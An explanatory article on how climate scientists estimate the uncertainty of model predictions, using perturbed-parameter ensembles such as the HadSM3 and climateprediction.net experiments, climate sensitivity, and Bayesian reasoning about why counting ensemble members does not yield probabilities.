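# Evaluating the predictive uncertainty of computer models: Bayesian forecasting and the lessons of climate-model ensembles

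## Climate models and the sources of uncertainty in their predictions

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land surface and ice by solving equations for how they move and exchange heat and water. Scientists use such models to estimate how the climate will change as carbon dioxide builds up in the air. One run of a model gives one answer, such as a warming of 3 °C, but doesn't show how far the real climate may differ from it. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to estimate that difference in two ways. Climate scientists ran a single model many times with different settings and looked at how much the answers varied. Statisticians used Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty as probability and revise it as observations come in, and added an explicit allowance for errors that no choice of settings can remove.

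### What a climate model computes

An atmosphere model is built on equations for the conservation of momentum, mass and energy, together with a relation between pressure, temperature and density. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the whole planet, so the program divides the air into boxes and calculates each box's state from its own state and its neighbours' states a short time earlier. It treats the ocean the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*, the atmosphere's boxes are now about 100 km wide, in some 50 layers, and the model moves forward in steps of 10 to 30 minutes. There are a few dozen such models, some with more than a million lines of code.

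A typical cumulus cloud is less than a kilometre across, much smaller than a grid box, so the equations cannot resolve it. Models must still account for clouds, because clouds reflect sunlight, trap heat and make rain. Modellers therefore use a formula to estimate the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from quantities the model does compute, a method called parameterisation. For example, the page *Parameterizations*, from the volunteer computing project climateprediction.net, describes estimating how much cloud and rain a box contains from its temperature and humidity. Radiation, turbulence near the ground and many other processes also need parameterisation. Slingo and Palmer (2011), in *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*, point out that such formulas start from physics but need empirical assumptions to complete them, and that observations are compatible with a range of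 formulas and parameter values.

Those adjustable numbers are the parameters. A good example is the entrainment rate, which sets how fast rising air mixes with its surroundings. When warm, moist air climbs in a cumulus tower it draws in cooler, drier air from the sides. In the simplest formulation, a plume carrying a mass of air M upward grows with height z according to

dM/dz = εM,

where ε is the entrainment rate. If ε is small, the plume stays warm and wet, climbs high and delivers water vapour to the upper air. If ε is large, the plume soon dilutes and stops lower down. Either way the choice affects how much heat escapes to space, since water vapour is a greenhouse gas. Field measurements can narrow the range for ε but cannot settle its value: real clouds mix at different rates depending on their size and surroundings, and the model needs one number to stand in for a whole population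 of them.

Modellers choose physically acceptable parameter values, run the model, compare it with observations and adjust the values, a routine they call tuning. *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the 2021 physical-science report by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives the fullest recent account of tuning. For the current generation of models, the most important global target is the balance between the energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere. Of 29 modelling groups, 23 reported that they do not tune to the observed warming trend, and 25 that they do not tune to the model's eventual response to carbon dioxide. For most models, then, that response is a result of the tuned model rather than a target of the tuning.

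Tuning is unavoidable and legitimate, but it usually ends with one combination of parameter values, and the modelling centre releases only the model version with those values. Other combinations may have performed about as well. *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles* (Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues, 2026) cites an American model for which several parameter settings were consistent with the present-day climate but produced very different temperature histories. A user who receives only the released version cannot see this uncertainty.

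### Four sources of uncertainty

The first source of uncertainty in a climate prediction is future emissions, and it is the only one outside climate science. How much carbon dioxide people will emit depends on choices they have not yet made. Modellers therefore run the model under several assumed emission paths, or scenarios, generally without assigning probabilities to them. The result is a projection, a statement of what the climate would do if emissions followed a given path.

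The starting state matters because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two runs of the same model that begin with very slightly different temperatures soon have different weather, and the state of their oceans may also differ for some years or decades. These differences hardly affect the global average temperature late in the century, but they can affect a single region's temperature considerably. The IPCC shows a case in which two runs of one model under the same scenario gave regional temperatures for 2081–2100 that differed by 1 °C.

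Parameter values are uncertain for the same reasons as the entrainment rate. Model structure is everything else about how the model is built, including the size of the boxes, the form of the equations and the processes left out. In the cloud example, ε is a parameter, while describing all the cumulus clouds in a box by one average plume is part of the structure. If that description is wrong, some error will remain whatever value ε takes. This is structural error, the part of a model's error that no choice of parameter values can remove.

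The IPCC groups parameters and structure together as uncertainty about how the climate responds. The distinction matters here because a modeller can explore parameters by changing numbers in an existing program, but exploring structure requires a different program, perhaps one that nobody knows how to write. The combined uncertainty is large enough that, by the middle of this century, the slowest-warming simulation under the IPCC's highest emission scenario warms less than the fastest-warming simulation under its lowest. The choice of emission scenario becomes the dominant source of uncertainty only towards the end of the century.

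### Three kinds of ensemble

An ensemble is a set of model runs that differ in some respect. Climate scientists use three main kinds and can repeat any of them under several emission scenarios.

| Ensemble | What differs from run to run | What the spread reflects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial-condition | the starting state of one model version | the starting state alone |
| Perturbed-parameter | the parameter values of one model | parameter values, plus some effect of the starting state |
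| Multi-model | the model itself | structure, parameter values and starting state together |

Only an initial-condition ensemble completely isolates the source of uncertainty it samples. Ouranos' *Ensembles of climate simulations*, a guide from a Canadian climate research consortium, notes that most large initial-condition ensembles have at least fifty members. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble (an older name is "perturbed physics ensemble"), runs with different parameters also diverge because of chaos, so modellers who want to separate the two effects run several starting states for every parameter setting. The main advantage of this kind of ensemble is that the modeller knows exactly which parameters changed and can trace differences in the output back to them. Its weakness is that every member has the same structure, so the IPCC warns that the spread may well understate the true uncertainty.

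To build a multi-model ensemble, modelling centres around the world run their own models under an agreed protocol and pool the results, mostly through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Slingo and Palmer call this an "ensemble of opportunity" because nobody chose its members to cover the range of possible outcomes. Each centre typically contributes its tuned version, so two models may disagree because they use different equations or parameter values, or because the weather happened to differ between the two runs. Carslaw and colleagues call the resulting spread an "unquantified mixture" and give the example of MIROC3, a Japanese model entered in an earlier round of CMIP with one parameter setting. Later perturbed-parameter runs showed that the same model could give an eventual warming of 4 to 10 °C for doubled carbon dioxide. The version in the pool lay at the bottom of that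 range, which nobody could have known from the pooled results alone.

The models are not independent either, because modelling centres borrow code from one another and build new models on old ones. Stephenson, Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical problems in the probabilistic prediction of climate change*, compare the collection to an evolutionary tree, in which closely related models are likely to share mistakes.

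### Climate sensitivity

Much of the work on these ensembles concerns a single number. Climate sensitivity, written S, is the eventual rise in global mean surface temperature after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and the climate has had time to settle. Two quantities determine it. The radiative forcing F is the energy imbalance that the doubling creates, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The feedback parameter λ is the extra energy that the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming, in watts per square metre per degree. After a warming of T degrees, the remaining imbalance is F − λT. Warming stops when this reaches zero, which gives

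S = F/λ.

*Climate sensitivity* (Gavin, 2004) puts the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at around 4 watts per square metre. Dividing this by a feedback parameter of 1.33 gives a sensitivity of 3 °C.

Feedbacks affect S through λ. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The Earth therefore sheds less extra energy per degree of warming, which makes λ smaller and S larger. Clouds can raise or lower λ, which is one reason cloud parameters attract so much attention.

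Because λ is in the denominator, an even spread in λ becomes a lopsided spread in S. Lowering λ from 1.33 to 1.00 raises the sensitivity by 1 °C, to 4 °C, but raising λ by the same amount, to 1.67, lowers the sensitivity by only 0.6 °C, to 2.4 °C. As λ approaches zero, S grows without limit. Collins, Chandler and colleagues (2012) explain in *Quantifying future climate change* that the historical record of warming, ocean heat and forcing therefore constrains only fairly weakly how high S might be. Better knowledge of the forcing would help more at the low end. Halving the standard deviation of the forcing would raise the fifth percentile of one published estimate of S from 1.6 to 2.5 °C.

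By 2021 the IPCC, drawing on several lines of evidence, judged that S was likely (a probability of at least 66 per cent) between 2.5 and 4.0 °C and very likely (at least 90 per cent) between 2.0 and 5.0 °C. The range across the latest models was wider than the very likely range.

### Variance, the Gaussian distribution and Bayes' theorem

Stephenson and colleagues point out that climate models produce temperatures and rainfall, not probabilities. Somebody has to add a statistical model to turn these outputs into probabilities, and three pieces of notation are enough to follow how this works.

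The variance of an uncertain quantity X is its average squared distance from its mean μ:

Var(X) = E[(X − μ)²],

where E stands for "the average of". Its square root is the standard deviation, σ. Variances are convenient because those of independent errors add up. Two independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine into one with a standard deviation of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is the familiar bell curve, which the mean and variance fix completely:

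X ~ N(μ, σ²).

About 68 per cent of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two.

Bayes' theorem tells a person how to revise a probability when new data arrive. Let x be a parameter setting and z a set of observations. Then

p(x | z) ∝ p(z | x) p(x).

The prior, p(x), is the probability given to the setting x before the observations. The likelihood, p(z | x), is the probability of seeing the observations z if x is the right setting. The posterior, p(x | z), is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all settings sum to one. For example, if only two entrainment rates are possible and they seem equally probable, each has a prior of 0.5. If the observed rainfall has a probability of 0.6 under the low rate and 0.2 under the high one, the posterior probability of the low rate is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent.

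The arithmetic is trivial, but the likelihood is hard to specify. Even the best parameter setting would not reproduce the rainfall exactly, and the expected size of the mismatch depends on the model's structural error. The Bayesian method represents this mismatch with an explicit term called the discrepancy.

### Why nobody can keep score

Weather forecasters also rely on imperfect models, but unlike climate scientists they can check their forecasts against many outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on several hundred occasions can count how often it rained. If the proportion is far from 70 per cent, the method needs correcting.

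Forecasters have found faults in ensembles by scoring them this way. Early weather ensembles varied only the starting state, and Slingo and Palmer report that the error of the average forecast grew faster than the spread between the members, so the forecasts were overconfident. Choosing better starting states reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because part of the uncertainty lay in the model itself. The spread came to match the error only after modellers added random variation to the parameterised processes.

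Seasonal forecasters have fewer cases to count, so they also run their models on past years and use the results to correct the forecast probabilities. A changing climate complicates this correction even for seasonal forecasts. The British system gave a 20 per cent chance of a cold winter in 2009–2010 when forecasters calibrated it against the previous 40 years. Slingo and Palmer report that calibrating it against only the previous 10 years would have raised the figure to over 40 per cent.

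A forecast for 2100 cannot be tested by counting how often similar forecasts came true, because its outcome will occur only once, long after anyone needed the forecast. The projection also assumes an emission path that the world may not follow. Past climate offers a partial check, but modellers have already used some of that record for tuning, and a parameterisation that works in today's climate may fail in a warmer one. Collins and colleagues note that researchers have used weather forecasters' reliability tests to judge how well ensembles reproduce the present climate, but cannot apply them to projections of the future. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that, because there is only one real climate to observe, a probability relating it to the models must be a degree of belief rather than a long-run frequency. This is why the Bayesian interpretation of probability is so influential in this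 field.

### A short chronology

Two statistical papers appeared in 2001, one by Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, the other by Peter Craig, Michael Goldstein, Jonathan Rougier and Allan Seheult. James Murphy and colleagues published their perturbed-parameter ensemble in 2004, and David Stainforth and colleagues published the first climateprediction.net ensemble in 2005. Papers by Rougier and by Murphy and colleagues followed in 2007, and the UK Climate Projections (UKCP09) came out in 2009.

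## Running one model with thousands of parameter settings

Before building a perturbed-parameter ensemble, modellers have to decide which parameters to change, how far to change each one, whether to change them one at a time or together, and how many starting states to try for each setting. Computer time is limited, so doing more of one means doing less of another. Rodwell and Palmer (2007), in *Using NWP to assess climate models*, counted about 15 billion possible settings for 23 parameters of one British atmosphere model, allowing mostly two or three values for each. Modellers can run only a tiny fraction of these, so an ensemble's results depend heavily on its design. Two experiments with the same model, in 2004 and 2005, differed greatly in both design and results.

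### One parameter at a time

James Murphy and colleagues carried out the 2004 experiment, mostly at the Met Office Hadley Centre, Britain's national centre for climate research. Their model, HadSM3, joins a full three-dimensional atmosphere to a very simple ocean, a single layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. To make up for the missing currents, the program adds or removes a prescribed amount of heat at each place. This ocean adjusts to extra carbon dioxide within a few decades instead of the many centuries a real ocean takes, so the team could do many more runs.

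The atmosphere model has roughly 100 parameters. Experts on its various parts picked 29 that control important small-scale processes, and they suggested plausible low and high values for each. A few of the 29 are simple on-off switches. Rodwell and Palmer list some of the others:

| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrainment rate coefficient | 0.6 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Relative humidity at which cloud forms | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
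| Rate at which cloud droplets turn to rain (per second) | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Cloud fraction at saturation | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Effective radius of ice particles (micrometres) | 25 | 30 | 40 |

The ranges differ greatly in width. The high value for entrainment is 15 times the low one, while for ice particles the ratio is only 1.6.

Murphy and colleagues changed one parameter at a time and left the rest at their standard values. They ran the resulting 53 model versions, including the standard one, with both present-day and doubled carbon dioxide. This design takes relatively little computing and makes causes easy to identify, because any difference from the standard version must come from the one changed parameter or from chance variation in the simulated weather. But it doesn't show what happens when two parameters change together.

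The team filled this gap with an assumption: the effects of separate changes add up. Rougier (2004), in *Brief Communication Arising re*, a statistician's comment on the experiment, wrote the assumption out as a formula. For any output of the model,

predicted output = standard output + Σ bⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ),

where xⱼ is the new value of parameter j, x̄ⱼ is its standard value and bⱼ is a slope worked out from the runs that changed only that parameter. Each parameter has one slope for increases and another for decreases. If changing one parameter lowers the feedback parameter λ by 0.2, and changing another lowers it by 0.3, the formula predicts a fall of 0.5 when both change.

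Murphy and colleagues used this formula, a simple form of what statisticians call an emulator, to predict the results of four million model versions that they never ran. They drew each parameter's value evenly from its expert range, a choice that later attracted much criticism. Ninety per cent of the predicted sensitivities lay between 1.9 and 5.3 °C, and the median was 2.9 °C. The team then gave more weight to versions whose predicted present-day climate was closer to the real one. This moved the range to 2.4 to 5.4 °C and the median to 3.5 °C.

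Rougier pointed out in a comment that the calculation had no term for the difference between the model's sensitivity and the real climate's. The range of 2.4–5.4 °C therefore describes what HadSM3 would do under various settings, although Murphy and colleagues had presented it as a range for the climate.

One of their findings didn't depend on the adding-up assumption. Planners who needed regional forecasts commonly scaled the map of changes from a single run to match different amounts of global warming. Murphy and colleagues tried this with the standard version and compared the scaled maps with those from the other 52 versions. For tropical rainfall, scaling captured less than 10 per cent of the variance. Changing a parameter alters where the rain falls as well as how much the planet warms, and planners can't see that from a single run.

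### The climateprediction.net experiment

To avoid assuming that the effects of separate parameter changes add up, modellers had to run the changes in combination, which took far more computing than the Hadley Centre could spare. For *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response* (2005), Stainforth, Aina and colleagues recruited volunteers, who downloaded HadSM3 and ran it on their home computers when the machines were idle. More than 90,000 people in over 140 countries had registered by the time the first results appeared. Each participant received one combination of parameter values and one starting state, and their computer sent back the results after simulating 45 years.

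The team changed only six parameters, all of which affect clouds and rain:

- the relative humidity at which cloud forms
- the amount of cloud water needed before rain starts
- the rate at which cloud water turns into rain
- the speed at which ice falls
- the cloud fraction at saturation
- the entrainment coefficient

Five of the six parameters could take three values each and the cloud fraction could take two, all from the earlier experiment. That makes 3⁵ × 2 = 486 combinations, few enough for the volunteers to cover most of them. The project varied six parameters instead of 29 so that researchers could see how the parameters interact.

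Each 45-year run had three phases of 15 years. In the first, the program held the sea surface at fixed temperatures and recorded how much heat it had to add or remove in each place to do so. These amounts stood in for ocean currents in the rest of the run. In the second phase, the sea temperature could vary while carbon dioxide stayed the same, which gave a control climate to compare with observations. In the third phase, carbon dioxide doubled.

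Fifteen years is too short for the warming to finish even with the simple ocean, so Stainforth and colleagues estimated the final value by fitting a curve,

ΔT(t) = S(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

to the warming after t years. Here S is the climate sensitivity and τ is the time the model version takes to respond. They report that the fit added little uncertainty, even for versions that warmed a great deal. It does miss feedbacks that take centuries to develop, such as those involving ice sheets or the deep ocean.

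The published analysis started from 2,578 runs, totalling more than 100,000 simulated years. Some were deliberate duplicates, sent to different computers as a check, and most of these gave identical results. Without the duplicates, there were 2,017 distinct runs. About 1.6 per cent of runs had obvious faults, such as a value that jumped from hundreds to hundreds of millions, probably because a computer had shut down at a bad moment or its owner had set the processor to run too fast. The team removed these, along with every run whose global temperature drifted by more than 0.02 °C a year towards the end of the control phase, because a model version that is already warming or cooling on its own can't give a clean measure of its response to carbon dioxide. This left 1,148 runs covering 414 model versions, an average of nearly three starting states per version.

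Stainforth and colleagues also left out the six of the 414 versions that cooled when carbon dioxide doubled. The cooling came from a known defect of the simplified ocean, which cannot move heat around in response to a changing climate. This gave them an independent reason for the exclusion, which matters because discarding versions for their results would normally be a bad sign in an experiment about the range of possible results.

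### Sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5 °C

The remaining 408 versions had climate sensitivities between 1.9 and 11.5 °C. Most clustered around 3.4 °C, the value for the standard version, and very few fell below 2 °C. The distribution had a long tail at the high end, with 4.2 per cent of the versions above 8 °C. The range was more than twice as wide as that across all the models in the IPCC's 2001 report. Statistical studies of past warming had already allowed for such high sensitivities, but no full climate model had produced one.

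Stainforth and colleagues couldn't tell what caused the clustering. These six parameters may have little effect on the global average, the experts' ranges may have been too narrow, or changes that pushed in opposite directions may often have cancelled out. They warned against treating the low and high values as true limits, because experts tend to underestimate uncertainty even about simple quantities, and many of these parameters have no clear physical meaning on which to base an estimate.

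The tail above 8 °C depended on one parameter, the entrainment coefficient. When the team excluded every version in which it had been changed, no version above 8 °C was left. Excluding every version with a changed rain threshold only raised the share above 8 °C from 4.2 to 4.9 per cent. If the designers had chosen a different sixth parameter instead of the entrainment coefficient, they would have reported a much lower maximum from the same model. Stainforth and colleagues therefore declined to turn their histogram into a probability distribution, because the 4.2 per cent reflects which settings they ran.

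Differences between regions were large even in versions with low climate sensitivity. In one version with a sensitivity of only 2.5 °C, much of North America warmed by over 4 °C, and rainfall dropped substantially east of the Mediterranean. That drop was missing from both the standard version and a version with a sensitivity of 10.5 °C, so the drying did not simply increase with global warming.

### Why comparison with observations rejected nothing

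The obvious response to a sensitivity of 11 °C is that the model version must be a bad one, and that it should give itself away by simulating today's climate badly. Stainforth and colleagues checked this with an error score based on five variables: temperature, sea-level pressure, rainfall, and the two ways in which heat passes between the surface and the air (directly, and through evaporation). For each variable j they compared the annual average in every grid box i with the observed value:

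Eⱼ² = Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where mᵢ is the model's value, oᵢ is the observed value and wᵢ allows for the area of the box. They divided each Eⱼ² by the same quantity for the standard version, averaged the five ratios and took the square root. A score of 1 means that a version is as accurate overall as the standard one, and a score of 1.5 means that its typical error is half as large again.

Every version, including those with high sensitivity, scored within the range of other leading climate models of the time, or better. The team therefore had no grounds for rejecting the high-sensitivity versions while still trusting the other models.

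The test was lenient, though. Its standard was the errors of existing models, which were considerable. It also used only annual averages near the surface, so a version could have the wrong seasons or a very unrealistic upper atmosphere without getting a worse score. No one could convert the score into a probability, because that required a statistical description of the errors, including how an error in one grid box relates to errors in neighbouring boxes, and the team acknowledged that they had none. A version that passed was no worse than existing models on five maps, which is weak evidence about how it will respond to carbon dioxide.

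### Why the effects of single changes did not add up

The volunteers had run both single parameter changes and combinations of them, so Stainforth and colleagues could test the assumption behind the earlier experiment. They added the changes in λ from the single-parameter versions to predict λ for each combination, converted the result to a climate sensitivity, and compared it with the sensitivity that the combination had actually produced.

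More than 20 per cent of the predictions were over two standard errors away from the simulated value. If the effects were additive and the errors roughly Gaussian, about 5 per cent should have missed by that much. The predicted sensitivities were also systematically too low, so the combinations tended to reduce λ by more than the sum of the individual effects.

Even where the sums are right on average, they are of little use for high sensitivities. HadSM3 has a forcing of about 3.75 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, so its standard sensitivity of 3.4 °C corresponds to a λ of about 1.1. An error of 0.1 either way in λ gives a range of only 3.1 to 3.8 °C. If several parameter changes together bring λ down to 0.4, the same error gives a range of 7.5 to 12.5 °C. In practice the error would be larger, since each added parameter adds its own uncertainty.

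This casts doubt on the upper end of the 2004 range. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that Murphy and colleagues had made a simple allowance for interactions between parameters. This widened the uncertainty around each prediction, but widening doesn't correct predictions that are too low on average. The upper limit of 5.4 °C was probably too low for HadSM3, and researchers spent the next few years studying whether it was also too low for the real climate.

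### What became of the 11 °C versions

The IPCC describes two attempts to apply more informative observations to the same set of runs. One used statistical relationships between climate sensitivity and maps of several present-day variables, and gave a 5–95 per cent range of 2.2 to 6.8 °C. The other used the difference between summer and winter temperatures, which most of the high-sensitivity versions exaggerated, and gave a range of 1.5 to 6.4 °C. Both ranges exclude 11 °C, but they differ from each other and from the range of Murphy and colleagues, even though all three come from the same climate model. The IPCC attributed the differences to the choice of parameters, the ranges that experts gave them and the way each team used observations.

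Rodwell and Palmer, at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, examined the entrainment coefficient directly. Rodwell later recalled in *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction* that they checked with Stainforth and found that every version with a sensitivity above 6 °C had the low entrainment value, a fifth of the standard one. All of those versions were suspect if that value was unrealistic.

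Rodwell and Palmer took their test from weather forecasting. A forecast starts from the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which combines new observations with the previous forecast. A single forecast may err in any direction, but if the model's physics is sound, its errors over the first few hours should average nearly zero across many forecasts. A consistent drift shows that processes such as convection and radiation are out of balance in the model when the atmosphere is in a realistic state. Rodwell and Palmer started a forecast every six hours for 31 days and measured the average drift over roughly the first six hours of each.

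With the standard entrainment value, the typical temperature drift was 0.38 °C per day. Dividing entrainment by five increased the temperature drift to 0.61 °C per day and the moisture drift by about two-thirds. Over the Amazon, which the pair examined most closely, convection heated the air much too strongly because the rising plumes lost too little of their moisture and buoyancy. Tripling entrainment increased the temperature drift less, to 0.45 °C per day, and left the moisture drift almost unchanged.

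They then gave the low-entrainment version a test much like the one Stainforth and colleagues had used, and it passed. Its error was 1.39 times that of the standard version, lower than the errors of some versions in the volunteer experiment. Since the same version clearly did worse on the forecasts, this is good evidence that the five-variable score was too lenient.

The evidence against the 11 °C versions is less direct. Rodwell and Palmer used their own centre's weather model, which has a different convection scheme, and they stressed that their result therefore puts no limit on the sensitivities found with HadSM3. Rodwell later wrote only that the maximum could be halved if the same result held for HadSM3. The penalty also depends on how one converts drift into a weight. One method Rodwell and Palmer proposed gave the low-entrainment version a weight of 0.18 and each of the three other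 versions 0.27 or 0.28, which makes it less credible than the others but hardly rules it out.

The forecast test can assess many parameter combinations with relatively few model versions. In the first few hours of a forecast, the effect of changing several parameters is roughly the sum of the effects of changing each one, because the processes have had little time to influence one another. Rodwell and Palmer estimated that about 1,275 model versions would be enough to assess all 15 billion combinations of their 23 parameters in this way. The test works only for fast processes such as clouds and convection, but most of the parameters in the 2004 experiment related to such processes.

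Joshi, Webb and colleagues (2010), in *Stratospheric water vapour and high climate sensitivity*, traced HadSM3's high sensitivity at low entrainment to water vapour in the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather. They studied the version from the 2004 experiment in which only entrainment was low. Its sensitivity is 6.8 °C, compared with 3.3 °C for the standard version in their runs. Sanderson and colleagues had found in 2008, from the volunteers' runs, that low entrainment makes the air at high levels moister, which strengthens the greenhouse effect even where the sky is clear.

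In the real atmosphere, air enters the stratosphere mainly over the tropics, passing through a layer so cold that almost all of its moisture freezes out. In the low-entrainment version, the barely diluted plumes make the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, very humid. Some of this humid air then moves sideways into the stratosphere outside the tropics without passing through the coldest layer. Even with carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level, the model's stratosphere holds over three times the observed amount of water vapour. When carbon dioxide is doubled, the concentration in places approaches 40 parts per million, about ten times the observed value.

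All this vapour traps heat. Joshi and colleagues calculated that the increase adds about 2.8 watts per square metre to the energy reaching the lower atmosphere, on top of the 3.75 from the carbon dioxide. To check that clouds were not the real cause, they split λ into a part for clear skies and a part for clouds, and then swapped the parts between the two versions:

| Clear-sky part from | Cloud part from | λ | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
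| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| standard version | standard version | 1.12 | 3.3 |
| standard version | low-entrainment version | 1.09 | 3.4 |
| low-entrainment version | standard version | 0.58 | 6.5 |
| low-entrainment version | low-entrainment version | 0.55 | 6.8 |

Swapping the clouds makes almost no difference. The clear-sky part explains 95 per cent of the gap between the two versions.

This argument is much stronger than one based on a poor overall score, which can reflect errors unrelated to the model's response to carbon dioxide. Here, the process that makes the model's stratosphere too humid before carbon dioxide doubles also produces the extra warming, so correcting the error would remove most of the extra sensitivity. The historical record supports this argument too. If the real stratosphere behaved like the model's, the 0.8 °C of warming in the twentieth century should have added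 almost 3 parts per million of water vapour, much more than observers have found.

Joshi and colleagues concluded that low entrainment is very unlikely to make the real climate this sensitive. Their conclusion does not cover other causes of high sensitivity. Low entrainment alone gives a sensitivity of about 7 °C, so other parameter changes must account for the rest in the versions near 11 °C, and neither Joshi's team nor Rodwell and Palmer tested those combinations. Joshi and colleagues also cite later work by Rougier and others in which HadSM3 reached fairly high sensitivities with more reasonable entrainment values.

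The main evidence against 11 °C now comes from outside this model and also underlies the IPCC's very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The hottest versions from 2005 have sensitivities more than twice the top of that range. They were still useful, because they showed that a respected model could pass the usual tests with a badly wrong stratosphere, and the search for the cause led to better tests.

### Parameters or starting states?

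More than half of the volunteer project's usable runs repeated model versions from different starting states. Ideally, one would test whether such repeats are worth the computing time by comparing huge ensembles with and without them, but this is impossible with a full climate model. de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth (2025) made the comparison with a tiny model in *Micro and macro parametric uncertainty in climate change prediction*.

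The model has five variables. Three describe the atmosphere (the strength of the westerly wind and the size of two large-scale waves) and change quickly. The other two, the differences in temperature and saltiness between the equatorial and polar ocean, change slowly. The model is chaotic, like the real climate, and a heating term that increases steadily over the first 100 years represents climate change. An ordinary laptop can run 1,000 copies of the model, each covering 200 simulated years, in a few hours, while a modern climate model can take a month or two on a supercomputer to complete a single run of 80 to 100 years.

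De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth first compared the effects of small uncertainties in starting values and in parameters. In one ensemble of 1,001 runs, the starting values differed by around 1 per cent. In others of the same size, all runs started from the same state and the parameters differed by around 1 per cent. Varying only the two parameters that link the ocean and atmosphere gave results much like those from varying the starting values. Varying five parameters, which they had picked by judgement as modellers usually do, widened the spread only slightly.

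Varying 14 of the 16 parameters at once gave very different results. The paper's summary puts the standard deviations at over 2.5 to 3.5 times those of the starting-state ensemble. Its detailed results describe peak *increases* of more than 250 per cent for the wind and 350 per cent for the ocean temperature, which would make the spreads about 3.5 and 4.5 times as large. Most of the increase came from a single parameter, a reference value for the temperature contrast between land and sea, which the researchers had overlooked when they picked their original five.

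The effects of varying parameters were not additive in this model either. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth counted a run as extreme if its ocean temperature was more than three standard deviations from the average of the starting-state ensemble. After 120 years, about 20 per cent of the runs with all 14 parameters varied were extreme. The percentages from varying the land-sea parameter alone and from varying the other 13 together summed to only 15 per cent.

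Small parameter changes can matter more than small changes in the starting state because they affect the model throughout the run. Runs that differ only in their starting state use the same equations, so they eventually cover the same range of conditions. Changing a parameter slightly changes the equations, so the run may end up covering a different range.

De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth also tried large parameter changes, with erratic results. Doubling or halving one of the parameters that link ocean and atmosphere had little effect, but changing another parameter by only an eighth turned chaotic behaviour into a regular cycle. Increasing the strength of the seasons by 10 per cent had a distinctive effect in the first 40 years and little effect later, while an increase of 30 per cent did roughly the opposite. This is a problem for experiments that try only a low, a middle and a high value,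 as both HadSM3 experiments did, because the results at an untested value may not lie between those at the tested values on either side.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real climate models. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth see no reason in principle for the effect to differ, but their model has three times as many parameters as variables, while a climate model has millions of variables and perhaps hundreds of parameters. The ratio between the two kinds of ensemble also depends on the choice of 1 per cent for both kinds of change. With changes a tenth as large, the ensembles might look more alike. The safest lesson is that an ensemble which varies a few hand-picked parameters can miss most of the uncertainty.

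Some simple algebra helps with the division of runs. Suppose that a modeller can afford N runs and uses them for m randomly chosen parameter settings with n starting states each, so that N = mn. Let σₚ be the standard deviation between settings and σₛ the standard deviation between runs of the same setting. The variance of the ensemble's average is then

σₚ²/m + σₛ²/N.

The first term shrinks only when there are more settings, while the second depends only on the total number of runs. With σₚ = 3 and σₛ = 1, close to the ratios in the small model, and N = 100, the variance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 for 100 settings with one starting state each. For 25 settings with four starting states each, it is 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37. Repeating settings is therefore a poor use of computer time when the aim is to estimate the overall average.

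A modeller who wants to separate the effect of the parameters from chance needs to run at least a few settings from several starting states. Anyone who wants to know how one particular setting behaves also needs repeats. Stainforth and colleagues needed them because they were comparing individual versions with predictions, and their average of nearly three starting states per version cut the random error by about 40 per cent. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth recommend running a small ensemble around each large parameter change, because a single run may not show that the model has started to behave in a completely different way.

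The right number of repeats also depends on the quantity being studied. In the 2004 experiment, parameters accounted for most of the spread in surface warming, but chance variation accounted for a much larger share of the spread in rainfall and air pressure, particularly outside the tropics. A team studying how each setting changes winter rainfall over Europe therefore needs more starting states per setting than a team studying global temperature, and can try fewer settings in the same computing time.

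## Why counting ensemble members does not give probabilities

In the 2005 experiment, 4.2 per cent of the model versions had a climate sensitivity above 8 °C. This is not the probability that the real climate is that sensitive, because the percentage depends on which parameters and values were chosen, and Stainforth and colleagues called their choice "relatively arbitrary".

Suppose the team had tried five values of the entrainment coefficient instead of three, and neither extra value had produced a version above 8 °C. The share of such versions would have dropped from 4.2 to about 2.5 per cent, although their number would not have changed.

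### Even sampling depends on the scale

Trying more values doesn't solve the problem. Even an ensemble with millions of evenly spaced settings would have an arbitrary shape, because settings that are evenly spaced on one scale are unevenly spaced on another. Climate sensitivity itself makes a simple example. Take the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide as 3.7 watts per square metre, so that

S = 3.7/λ,

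and suppose someone knows only that S lies between 1 and 10 °C. The matching range for the feedback parameter λ is 0.37 to 3.7. A person who claims to know nothing more could spread the probability evenly over either range, with very different results:

| | Even in S | Even in λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that S is below 2 °C | 11% | 56% |
| Chance that S is above 4.5 °C | 61% | 14% |
| Median of S | 5.5 °C | 1.8 °C |

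In the middle row, values above 4.5 on the S scale make up (10 − 4.5)/(10 − 1), or 61 per cent, of the range. On the λ scale, S exceeds 4.5 when λ is below 3.7/4.5 = 0.82, and these values make up (0.82 − 0.37)/(3.7 − 0.37), or 14 per cent, of the range.

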